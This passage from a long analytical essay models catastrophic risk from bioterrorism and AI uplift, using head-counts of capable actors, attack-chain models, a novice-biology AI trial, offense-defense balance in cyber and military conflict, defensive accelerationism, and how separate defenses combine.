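| 5,000 | 1,400 years | 100 years | 20 years | 170 years |

Growth barely affects the first row but greatly changes the second. At 2% growth, the count of 5,000 rises to about 145,000 after 170 years, so a low count today is reassuring only if it stays low. Sotos prefers the 1% column for planning because policymakers can compare it with the time needed to develop a defense.

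Righetti makes the most detailed count. He sorts people by education and estimates what share of each group could make a virus as complex as influenza if they had the equipment, and what share of those would succeed outside a proper laboratory without getting caught. His median estimate is 89,000 people worldwide, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. About 150,000 people have laboratory doctorates in biology and enough money, and he guesses that a fifth of them could do the laboratory work. He puts the share at only 1% among 20 million graduates in science and engineering, but that 1% still outnumbers the capable specialists.

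These 89,000 people could not end civilization, and they might fail even to start an epidemic. Righetti gives a released virus about a one in five chance of killing more than 10,000 people, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if it does. The same person therefore appears at several points on the curve, with a different chance of success at each. N(D) treats ability as yes-or-no, which is a crude approximation for biology.

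Two independent assessors could easily differ by a factor of 20 in their counts. Some of Righetti's interviewees doubted that even a trained biologist could reproduce a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online help. The experts and experienced forecasters he surveyed gave estimates of the success rate that spanned several orders of magnitude.

### Numbers of steps and kinds of actor

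A head-count weighs a lone graduate and a national weapons program equally. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models how such actors differ in their chances of success. It treats a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. An actor's chance at each step rises with the actor's power, slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off. In the model, power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and few strong ones.

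In this model, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, even though there are far more weak ones. For example, suppose 10,000 weak actors and ten strong actors all try. Each weak actor has a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and each strong actor has a 90% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes by 10 strong actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
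| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

When an attack requires five steps, nearly all the successes come from the ten strong actors, but when it requires two, more than nine in ten come from the weak actors. Sandberg and Nelson find the same reversal, which can happen quickly as the number of steps falls.

If an AI tool raised a weak actor's chance from 10% to 50% at only one of five steps, the weak group's expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. If it did so at all five, they would rise to more than 300. A model that explains one step very well might therefore change very little, while one that gives moderate help with every step could change who the likely attackers are. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed likewise doubted that any single hard step holds everyone back.

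People who disagree about the length of the chain also disagree about whom to watch. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that work on AI and biology focuses too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and organized groups. By contrast, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI will make biological weapons much more accessible, so that most of the future risk will come from poorly resourced actors. The chain model can accommodate the first view if the chain is long and the second if it is getting shorter.

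### Checking the counts against the record

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, organization and the intent to kill. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, in today's money, on weapons of mass destruction. After several failed attempts at biological weapons, it turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, according to Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

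A count based on money and credentials would probably have included Aum among the actors able to kill far more than 14 people. Its failure is good evidence that such counts are too high. Its relevance today is less clear, because biological techniques have become simpler since the 1990s and one group's failure is also quite compatible with a success rate of one in five.

The record of attacks of all kinds is longer. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted several mathematical curves to the deadliest attacks in a worldwide database. One was a power law, in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes attacks rarer by the same factor. The September 11, 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event. Clauset and Woodard still estimated an 11 to 35% chance of at least one attack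 that large since 1968, so September 11 need not be an exception to the general pattern.

Their curve may not hold for a million deaths or a billion, because it describes the weapons that attackers have actually used and doesn't account for weapons that copy themselves. Bostrom's threshold is 400,000 times the toll of September 11. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published comment, casts doubt on even more modest forecasts based on history alone. For example, somebody who used the record in 1864 to predict how many US presidents would be killed in office over the next 40 years would have answered zero, but three were killed. The comment adds that terrorist attacks fit models in which one attack makes others more likely, which is a problem for Sotos's model because its entities never copy one another.

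The absence of catastrophes doesn't refute Sotos's numbers either. With 180,000 capable people and P at one in ten million, the world would have a 41% chance of getting through 50 years unharmed. With 5,000 people, the chance would be over 97%, so 50 years without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the smaller count.

The record shows only the product of N(D) and p, so biological attacks could be rare because hardly anyone can carry them out or because hardly anyone wants to. David Manheim's first explanation, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that most people have no wish to commit terrorism and are busy with other things. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, technical limits explain most of the rarity, and many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If the essay is right, a tool that multiplies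 the number of capable people will multiply attacks almost as much. If attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, many of the newly capable people will not use that ability.

### Do skill and the wish to kill go together?

If Bostrom's figure of one willing person in a million is right, and willingness is unrelated to skill, then 5,000 capable people would include 0.005 willing ones on average, 180,000 would include 0.18, and a million would include one. At Esvelt's count, most likely nobody in the world would be both capable and willing.

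Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the overlap may be smaller still. Somebody able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, all of which make mass murder less likely. He grants that there are exceptions, but they are rare. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

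People who intend harm can also acquire the skill to cause it. Sotos mentions the extreme case of someone who learns a technology specifically to end civilization. For that person P equals one, and an average over 180,000 harmless scientists is not useful.

Righetti guesses that, each year, 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus as a weapon, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million other people. That makes the biologists ten times as likely to try as the graduates. Righetti and Amodei may be describing different choices, which would explain why they appear to contradict each other. A biologist may be less likely than average to want to kill, but much more likely to think of using a virus after deciding to.

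Amodei worries that AI will break whatever protective link exists. A "disturbed loner" who lacks the discipline to train as a virologist could have an AI explain the process step by step over weeks or months. The average P among capable people would then rise along with E, because the newcomers would not have gone through the years of training that now filter out most of the violent and unstable.

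Righetti thinks the best objection is that would-be attackers may not use an AI model's help. An attacker might well catch the disease, a virus can't easily be aimed at particular victims, and slow laboratory work does not fit the military fantasies of many violent men. The work also takes patience. He estimates that of every 100 people who would put a month's effort into a biological weapon, about 32 would last three months and only 8 a year. An AI model that cut the job to three months would therefore help four times as many people as one that only raised the odds of success for those prepared to work for a year.

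Amodei replies that this is weak protection, because motives shift unpredictably, ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers can be very patient, and the combination has to occur only once. He still thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he expects the risk to accumulate across millions of people over a few years. This is essentially Sotos's formula in words, and like the formula it depends on P, which nobody has measured.

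### What AI has added so far

Ability is easier to test than motive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off.

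Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

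So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but it seems unlikely to have tripled it.

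Amodei gives a higher figure, writing that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical background. Anthropic's measurements are compatible with the trial's result if models help more with the areas Anthropic tested than with the whole job. A count of capable actors depends on how many people can do the whole job, which is a reason to give the trial more weight.

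The participants' opinions were consistent with this result. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, though later models may not. The trial tested mid-2025 systems with people who had four hours' training in using them, so its result doesn't show the most that AI could help in 2026.

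E can be calculated by splitting the population into groups, multiplying the number of people in each group by the share who can succeed, and adding the results. Uplift increases that share. If 1% of Righetti's 20 million science and engineering graduates can do the laboratory work, that group contributes 200,000 people. If the trial's factor of 1.4 applied to them, the number would rise to 280,000. Righetti's main AI scenario supposes that a trial finds another ten graduates in every hundred succeeding, which would raise the share to 11% and the number to 2.2 million, before subtracting those stopped by practical obstacles or the police.

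The trial found nothing close to a ten-point gain, but it was too small to rule one out. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, about 17% of people would finish with AI, compared with 6.6% without it, a gain of nearly 11 points. The comparison is approximate because Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, defined his threshold for influenza and a three-month period. Still, a finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with an effect that would matter a great deal across 20 million people.

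In Righetti's scenario, which also assumes that AI helps with planning an attack, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Under Sotos's formula, the median wait for the first such epidemic would fall from roughly 460 years to 70. The risk grows sevenfold while the number of capable people grows elevenfold, because most of the added people are ones Righetti thinks are less likely to try, even after he doubles their rate of trying to allow for AI. His 90% range for the new yearly chance is 0.15% to 13%. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

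## The cost of attack against the cost of defense

A count of the people capable of an attack leaves out how well others can defend against it. Five thousand people who can make a dangerous virus are a smaller problem if a vaccine is cheap and ready than if it takes years to develop. Strategists call the relative ease of attacking and defending, given the technology available to both sides, the offense-defense balance. Nearly everyone who uses the term agrees on this basic definition, but they measure different things, according to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019).

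### Three meanings of the balance

Some writers define the offense-defense balance by relative cost. Sean Lynn-Jones compared what an attacker must spend to win with what the defender has spent. If it takes $3 million to conquer a country that spends $1 million on its defense, the balance is 3:1. Others hold spending equal and look at the outcome. Stephen Van Evera suggested using the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources.

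Robert Jervis, who set out the theory in 1978, also included the advantage of striking first in it. Garfinkel and Dafoe follow later scholars in treating that advantage as a separate subject. A state may want to strike first even where attacking is expensive, if it fears that waiting would be worse, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike".

Relative cost and the chance of success can lead to opposite conclusions about how well defended a target is. Suppose a criminal must outspend a company three to one to be sure of breaking into its computers, but has a 10% chance of breaking in by spending the same amount as the company. The company looks well defended by cost, but a criminal who tries 20 such companies at even spending will get into two of them on average, and has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. Cost is the more useful measure for a state with a single enemy, while the chance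 of success is more useful for anyone facing thieves who don't care whom they rob.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender must spend to cancel one more unit of attack, divided by what that unit costs the attacker. Its best-known use was in the 1980s debate over American missile defense. In a February 1985 speech in Philadelphia, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms-control adviser, discussed how the United States and the Soviet Union might rely less on nuclear missiles and more on defenses against them. He said missile defenses should be deployed only if they were feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The last condition requires a cost-exchange ratio below 1, so that adding to the defense costs less than adding enough missiles to overcome it.

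Nitze compared costs at the margin because the cost of each addition determines whether the other side can defeat a shield by building more missiles. The Soviets were threatening to do that. A week after the speech, the deputy secretary of state wrote in a private note, reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that the Soviets were doing all they could to argue that American defenses would force them to build up their missile force.

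The two sides disagreed sharply about the ratio, and both were estimating the cost of systems that nobody had built. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quotes a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2% as much as the American system, which means the defense would cost 50 to 100 times as much as the countermeasures. Heritage replied that most countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics alleged.

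The cost ratio is easier to calculate for drones. Suppose, with invented prices, that an attack drone costs $20,000 and an interceptor missile costs $1 million. If each interceptor has a four-in-five chance of hitting and the defender fires again after each miss, stopping one drone takes 1.25 interceptors on average. That costs $1.25 million, or 62.5 times the price of the drone, so the defense fails Nitze's test by a wide margin.

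Firing may still be sensible, because the ratio of the two prices leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. If the drone is heading for a $100 million power station and has an even chance of destroying it, the defender is spending $1.25 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

The cost ratio also leaves out how much money each side has. A thousand drones would cost the attacker $20 million to send and the defender $1.25 billion to counter. A rich state could pay that once, but if the attacker sent a thousand every week, the defender would need $65 billion a year to counter about $1 billion worth of drones, and few states could keep that up. A small group that can raise only $200,000 can buy only ten drones, however favorable its cost ratio.

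The number of targets can matter more than either. Suppose the country has 200 power stations, too far apart to share interceptors. The defender needs about 125 interceptors at every station to stop 100 drones at whichever one the attacker picks. The interceptors would cost $25 billion and the drones $2 million, a ratio of 12,500 to 1. Halving the price of an interceptor would halve this ratio. Launchers that could each cover ten stations would cut it by nine-tenths, so increasing a defense's range may help more than lowering its price.

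### What happens when both sides spend more

Lynn-Jones's definition assumes that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so if $3 million beats $1 million, then $6 million must beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe disagree, arguing that in many conflicts, growing investment on both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their clearest example concerns software flaws that a program's makers and users don't yet know about, which attackers prize because nobody has fixed them. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders, counted together, find and fix D of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed:

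usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these averages.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of the ones it finds. As the defenders get closer to finding every flaw, fewer remain for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation.

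The turning point comes when each side finds half the flaws, but the defenders are still far from safe at that point because an attacker may need only one. In this model, the defenders must find 99 of the 100 flaws before an equally active attacker expects to have no more than one left. The trend can therefore favor defense for a long time while break-ins remain easy.

Ground invasions follow the same pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. Attackers need twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and a unit is the most troops that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has one unit, the defender puts 0.1 units at each point, while the attacker sends everything to one of them and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, a total of 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit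 at every point, and the attacker can't send more than twice that to any of them, so the invasion fails.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the German invasion of France in 1940. France had not extended the Maginot Line, its string of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the gap. They think France might well have done better if both sides had had twice the resources. They make a similar case about the Normandy landings, where Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops over many plausible beaches. Both cases rest on guesses about what would have happened with different resources, so the evidence for the pattern is mainly mathematical.

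The pattern appears when four conditions are met: defenders can hold any point they fully cover, they can eventually afford to cover every point, gaps exist before then, and holding every point defeats the whole attack. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80% of the time. On average, one missile in 25 gets through, so four get through when 100 missiles meet 200 interceptors, and 40 when 1,000 meet 2,000. If both sides spend more at the same ratio, the attacker benefits, unless the ship could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation plausible for drones but far from certain.

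They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

The software model also has weaknesses, some of which its designers point out. It assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but people write new code all the time, and defenders can reach saturation only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also treats a flaw as fixed once any defender has found it, although a hospital that hasn't installed the update is still exposed. On the other hand, it assumes that the two sides search independently. If they used similar automated tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defenders, and if they found identical flaws, the attacker would have none left to use.

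### Whose attack, and whose defense?

Rebecca Slayton argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that the balance between offense and defense exists only for a specific operation between specific adversaries, not for whole forms of conflict like those Garfinkel and Dafoe's curves describe. In her view, it depends on the adversaries' skill in managing complicated technology and on how complicated their goals are. She would measure it by comparing the attacker's benefits minus costs with the defender's.

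Slayton grants that complexity helps attackers in principle, because defenders of a large system are unlikely to find all its flaws before attackers do. But defenders have complete access to their own systems, and a well-run organization can scan them continually and keep its software up to date. She attributes most defensive failures to bad management. Attackers have mostly succeeded at simple goals such as stealing data. Sabotaging a machine is harder, because the attacker has to understand the machine as well as the computer that controls it. Engineers often pass on that knowledge in person without writing it down, so getting it may take human spies.

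Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment machinery and became public in 2010. According to *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. If the figures were $300 million and $30 million, for example, Iran spent a tenth as much as the attackers. Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear program by less than three months.

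The attack was a poor bargain on cost alone, but Slayton estimates that both sides valued the program at about $10 billion a year, so a three-month delay could have been worth up to $2.5 billion. The attackers could therefore think the operation worthwhile despite its cost. This is a reason to worry about power grids and water systems even where attacking them is expensive.

Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's work, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier and suggested that public breaches and wargames could supply better probabilities of success. Slayton replied that many victims keep breaches secret and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. She had also asked an organizer of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts it took to break in, but the organizers hadn't counted because recording each attempt would have distracted the participants.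 Her own figures are estimates only to the nearest order of magnitude, and they took a great deal of work even for one unusually well-documented attack.

The offense-defense balance is hard to use as a category. Two assessors classifying "cyberattack" can reach opposite answers if one is thinking of a thief stealing a clinic's records and the other of a state trying to wreck a centrifuge. Even when they agree on the operation, they may disagree about its cost. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn notes that published cost estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million.

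### AI and computer security

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed the literature and collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. He then considered how AI might change each one, but ran no tests. He concludes that the question of which side has the advantage is too broad for one answer.

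A question from his shorter brief shows why. If AI drastically cut the cost of everything in computer security, would defenders benefit most because they currently spend so much more? The cost-exchange ratio can't be used to answer this, because halving both sides' costs leaves the ratio unchanged but lets an attacker with a fixed budget attack twice as often.

Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to speed up the slow parts of an attack, such as studying a target and turning a flaw into a working break-in, and to give novices better tools. Defenders can use AI to clean up old code, check settings and install updates, jobs that already overwhelm them. They also control the systems under attack, so they can slow down suspicious connections or require a person to approve the deletion of important files. They can run powerful AI on their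 own servers, while an intruder trying to stay hidden may have to use a smaller model.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on its reliability. A faulty update can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. An erratic but occasionally brilliant AI system is therefore more useful for attack, while a dependable but unexceptional one is more useful for defense. Lohn complains that AI developers get more credit for novelty than for dependability.

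Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders must also fix them. Lohn's worst case is an AI system that suddenly finds many new flaws before anyone can repair them. Some flaws are in hardware and difficult to repair at all. Others need a software update that takes a system offline during installation, so hospitals and factories put it off. Lohn recommends funding ways to update systems while they run, and software whose security can be proved mathematically, which would leave even a very capable attacker with fewer flaws to find.

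Many tests of AI measure only attack. If a model breaks into a simulated network that nobody is defending, the result shows what an attacker might do with the model but not what a defender could do with it. The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues has the same limitation for biology, since no one in it was using AI to detect an outbreak or make a vaccine. A count of the flaws a model finds is relevant to both sides, but it measures defense only if someone also records how many are fixed and how soon. To measure the balance between attack and defense, researchers would have to give both sides the technology and let them respond to each other.

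Without such tests, expert opinion has shifted. In May 2025 Lohn thought that layered defenses, in which an intruder has to get past several barriers in turn, looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was warning that this strategy was breaking down against attackers who adapt and operate on a large scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), which summarizes his article. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them respond faster and at larger scale, but that the newest systems may help attackers more, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run.

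A mathematical model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives another reason for concern. It compares what one more unit of AI does for each side, and calls the attacker's gain divided by the defender's gain R. Attack has the advantage when R is above 1. In the model, attacking AI has two effects: it strengthens attacks, and it makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect adds a term to R:

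erosion premium = d × e

Here d is how much the defender has invested in AI, and e is the fraction of effectiveness that the defender's AI loses for each extra unit of attacking AI. If e is 5% and the defender has invested four units, the premium is 0.2. If the defender hasn't invested in AI, the premium is zero because the attacker has nothing to erode. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, heavy investment eventually closes the gaps, whereas here it also gives the attacker more to gain by undermining the defense. R describes only the next unit of investment. The eventual outcome also depends on what AI costs each side and how each responds to the other.

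AI's effect on the balance between attack and defense may depend most on the defender. An article in Lawfare predicts that AI will make the least difference when states attack rich organizations, because large networks produce a lot of data and defensive AI works better with more of it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a worse outlook for organizations that trail the best-protected companies. They get some security from using Apple's devices or Google's servers, but they often also run homemade software that nobody else will protect. If both accounts are right, AI could leave a large bank about as safe as before and a small clinic much less safe, and an average over the two would hide this difference.

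One response is to give defenders the most capable models first. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if there are 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 50, the attacker can use 25. If early access lets the defenders find 80, the attacker can use only ten. The advantage lasts until attackers get comparable tools, for example from open models that anyone can download, and it helps only if users install the fixes before then. Central control over a model can therefore support distributed hardening, but only for the defenders the developer chooses to admit. Lohn warns that restricted access could give some customers stronger protection than others.

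### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to deliberately tilt the balance toward defense. He proposed this in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to the P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism*, the essay responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and offered an alternative to effective accelerationism, which favors faster technological progress of every kind. Buterin agrees that technology is good but thinks it matters a great deal which technologies come first. He calls his position "d/acc". In Buterin (2025), *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, the "d" stands for decentralized and democratic as well as defensive.

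Buterin divides defense into four fields, two in the physical world and two in the digital one. Physical defense protects people and infrastructure from large-scale damage, for example with communications that keep working after an attack. Biological defense includes air filters, monitoring of sewage for disease, and vaccines that are quick to make. Computer defense includes encryption and ways to prove a fact about oneself without revealing anything else. Information defense helps people judge what is true. He separates computer defense from information defense by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's account is a thief, but people disagree about what counts as misinformation.

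He claims that better tools in all four fields can protect people without an authority that decides who is dangerous or what is true. In information defense, he points to Community Notes, a system on the social network X that corrects posts without needing an official to rule on the facts. It attaches a correction to a post when users who normally disagree with each other both find the correction helpful.

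The claim is strongest for encryption, which costs a user almost nothing and, as far as anyone knows, is extremely expensive to break. Its cost-exchange ratio is far below 1, and it protects the person who adopts it. Air filters work even against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, but somebody has to pay for them in schools and stations, where most of the benefit goes to other people. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a program for companies building defensive technology. That should help most where customers will pay for their own protection, but it leaves open much of Nielsen's question about who funds the rest.

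*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Buterin has misread the theory he relies on. According to the post, technologies don't have a fixed balance, and their effects depend on how states respond to one another. Missile defenses can make war more likely because a country that expects them to stop a weakened retaliation may be more willing to strike first, and its rival knows this. Nitze addressed a related danger with his condition that defenses be survivable, warning, as Time reported, that vulnerable ones "would themselves be tempting targets". The post concludes that peace comes more from statecraft than from inventions.

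This objection is serious for shields but much less so for sewage monitoring, which no neighbor has reason to fear. The critic accepts that AI and especially biotechnology differ from the usual military cases, and that some defensive acceleration is very promising if done carefully and at sufficient scale.

Making defense somewhat easier might also make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes many weapons and the wars that still break out are large. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less destructive. A small improvement in defense could therefore move two rivals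 from this second-best situation to the worst one. The argument applies poorly to an engineered plague, because an arms build-up does not deter the people Bostrom fears, and a quick victory for them would not be less destructive.

Defensive research can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues point out that building AI to counter AI-enabled threats may speed up offensive capabilities, sometimes in unpredictable ways. For example, attackers can also use a tool designed to find flaws so that they can be fixed. Buterin's emphasis on choosing between technologies partly addresses this problem, since an air filter or a stronger lock is of little use to an attacker. It helps less with general-purpose AI, where the same model can be used for both attack and defense.

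AI may also advance faster than people can install filters and secure software. Buterin therefore goes beyond voluntary defense. According to Coinlive, his 2025 essay proposes legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, along with a global "soft pause" mechanism built into industrial computing hardware. Liability needs courts but not a surveillance state. The pause would be a form of central control, because somebody would have to be able to restrict powerful computers around the world.

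## How separate defenses combine

Even if protection is cheap and effective at every target, society may not be safe, because separate defenses can combine in different ways. Suppose 1,000 targets each face one attack, and each has a 99% chance of stopping it. If every target bears only its own loss, attackers get through at about ten of them and the other 990 are unharmed. If a single breach harms everyone, as when one laboratory lets a contagious virus escape, all 1,000 must hold, and the chance of that is

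0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

The chance of at least one breach is therefore above 99.99%. To bring it down to 1%, each target would have to stop about 99.999% of attacks, which means failing a thousand times less often. The cost-exchange ratio at a single target is the same in both cases.

This calculation assumes that the targets fail independently. If all 1,000 relied on the same product, and one attack in a hundred defeated it everywhere at once, the chance of any breach would be only 1%. The average loss would still be ten targets, but it would come from a 1% chance of losing all 1,000. Identical defenses therefore help when one breach would ruin everyone, but they are dangerous when losses would otherwise stay separate.

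### Minimum, sum and maximum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways in which individual efforts can add up to a public good, meaning something that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. In the notation of Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, x₁ to xₙ are the individual efforts and X is the amount that society gets:

- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
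- Total effort: X = x₁ + … + xₙ
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) illustrates three ways defenses can combine, using a city under attack. The strength of the city's wall may depend on the builders' total effort. If attackers come over the wall at its lowest point, only the laziest builder's section matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, its safety depends on the best builder.

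The rule affects where an extra unit of protection does most good. Suppose three towns make efforts of 2, 5 and 8.

| | Weakest link | Total effort | Best shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efforts of 2, 5 and 8 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| The lowest town adds 2 | 4 | 17 | 8 |
| The highest town adds 2 | 2 | 17 | 10 |

Many real defenses fall between these rules. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) gives a formula that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and weights each one. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the three towns would get 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5, and an extra unit from the weakest town would add four times as much as one from the strongest. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls such cases "weaker link". Protection against pandemics is probably one of them, since a country with careless laboratories endangers its neighbors, but the neighbors' own hospitals still make a difference.

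An attacking group's success often depends on its best member rather than its worst. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyzes a contest in which the attackers follow this rule and the defending group is only as good as its worst member. If all the attackers have equal stakes, one does the work and the rest free ride. This does the attackers little harm, but a single defender who free rides can undo the work of all the others.

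*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) shows how quickly extra targets hurt a defender in this position. Two sides divide their budgets among n targets, and the attacker needs only one breach. If the defender has budget D and the attacker has budget A, and both play as well as possible, the defender's chance of success is

1 − nA / 2D, if D is at least nA

D / 2nA, if D is smaller

With equal budgets and one target, the defender succeeds half the time. With ten targets, the chance falls to 5%, and the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget to raise it back to 50%, or 50 times to reach 90%. Halving the number of targets helps the defender as much as doubling its budget. Bostrom's proposal to leave all DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers would work partly by reducing the number of targets. The result assumes that every target is equally exposed, which makes it an extreme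 case.

People can also protect themselves in ways that put others at greater risk. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) lists "weakest target" among the rules that researchers have added since. Under this rule, attackers choose whoever is least protected, and the others escape. A better lock may then just send the burglar next door. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* describes a company that moves its office to the suburbs to avoid terrorism, which changes the safety of those who stay behind. Adding up people's precautions could therefore overstate how much safer they have made society as a whole.

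### How much protection stops contagion?

Contagious harm is an intermediate case. One failure spreads to others, but the spread dies out if enough people have protection. Let R be the number of people whom each case infects when nobody is immune. If a share s of the population is immune, each case infects R × (1 − s) others. An outbreak stops growing once this number is no more than 1, which requires

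s ≥ 1 − 1/R

Protection rarely works every time, so more people must adopt it than the formula gives. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* calculates the necessary coverage by dividing the share of people who must be immune by the effectiveness of the vaccine. When R is 3, two-thirds of people must be immune. If protection works 80% of the time, about 83% must adopt it (0.667 / 0.8). The table uses immunity thresholds from *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target*.

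| R | Share who must be immune | Coverage if protection works 80% of the time | Coverage if it works 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 90% | Impossible | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | Impossible | 100% |

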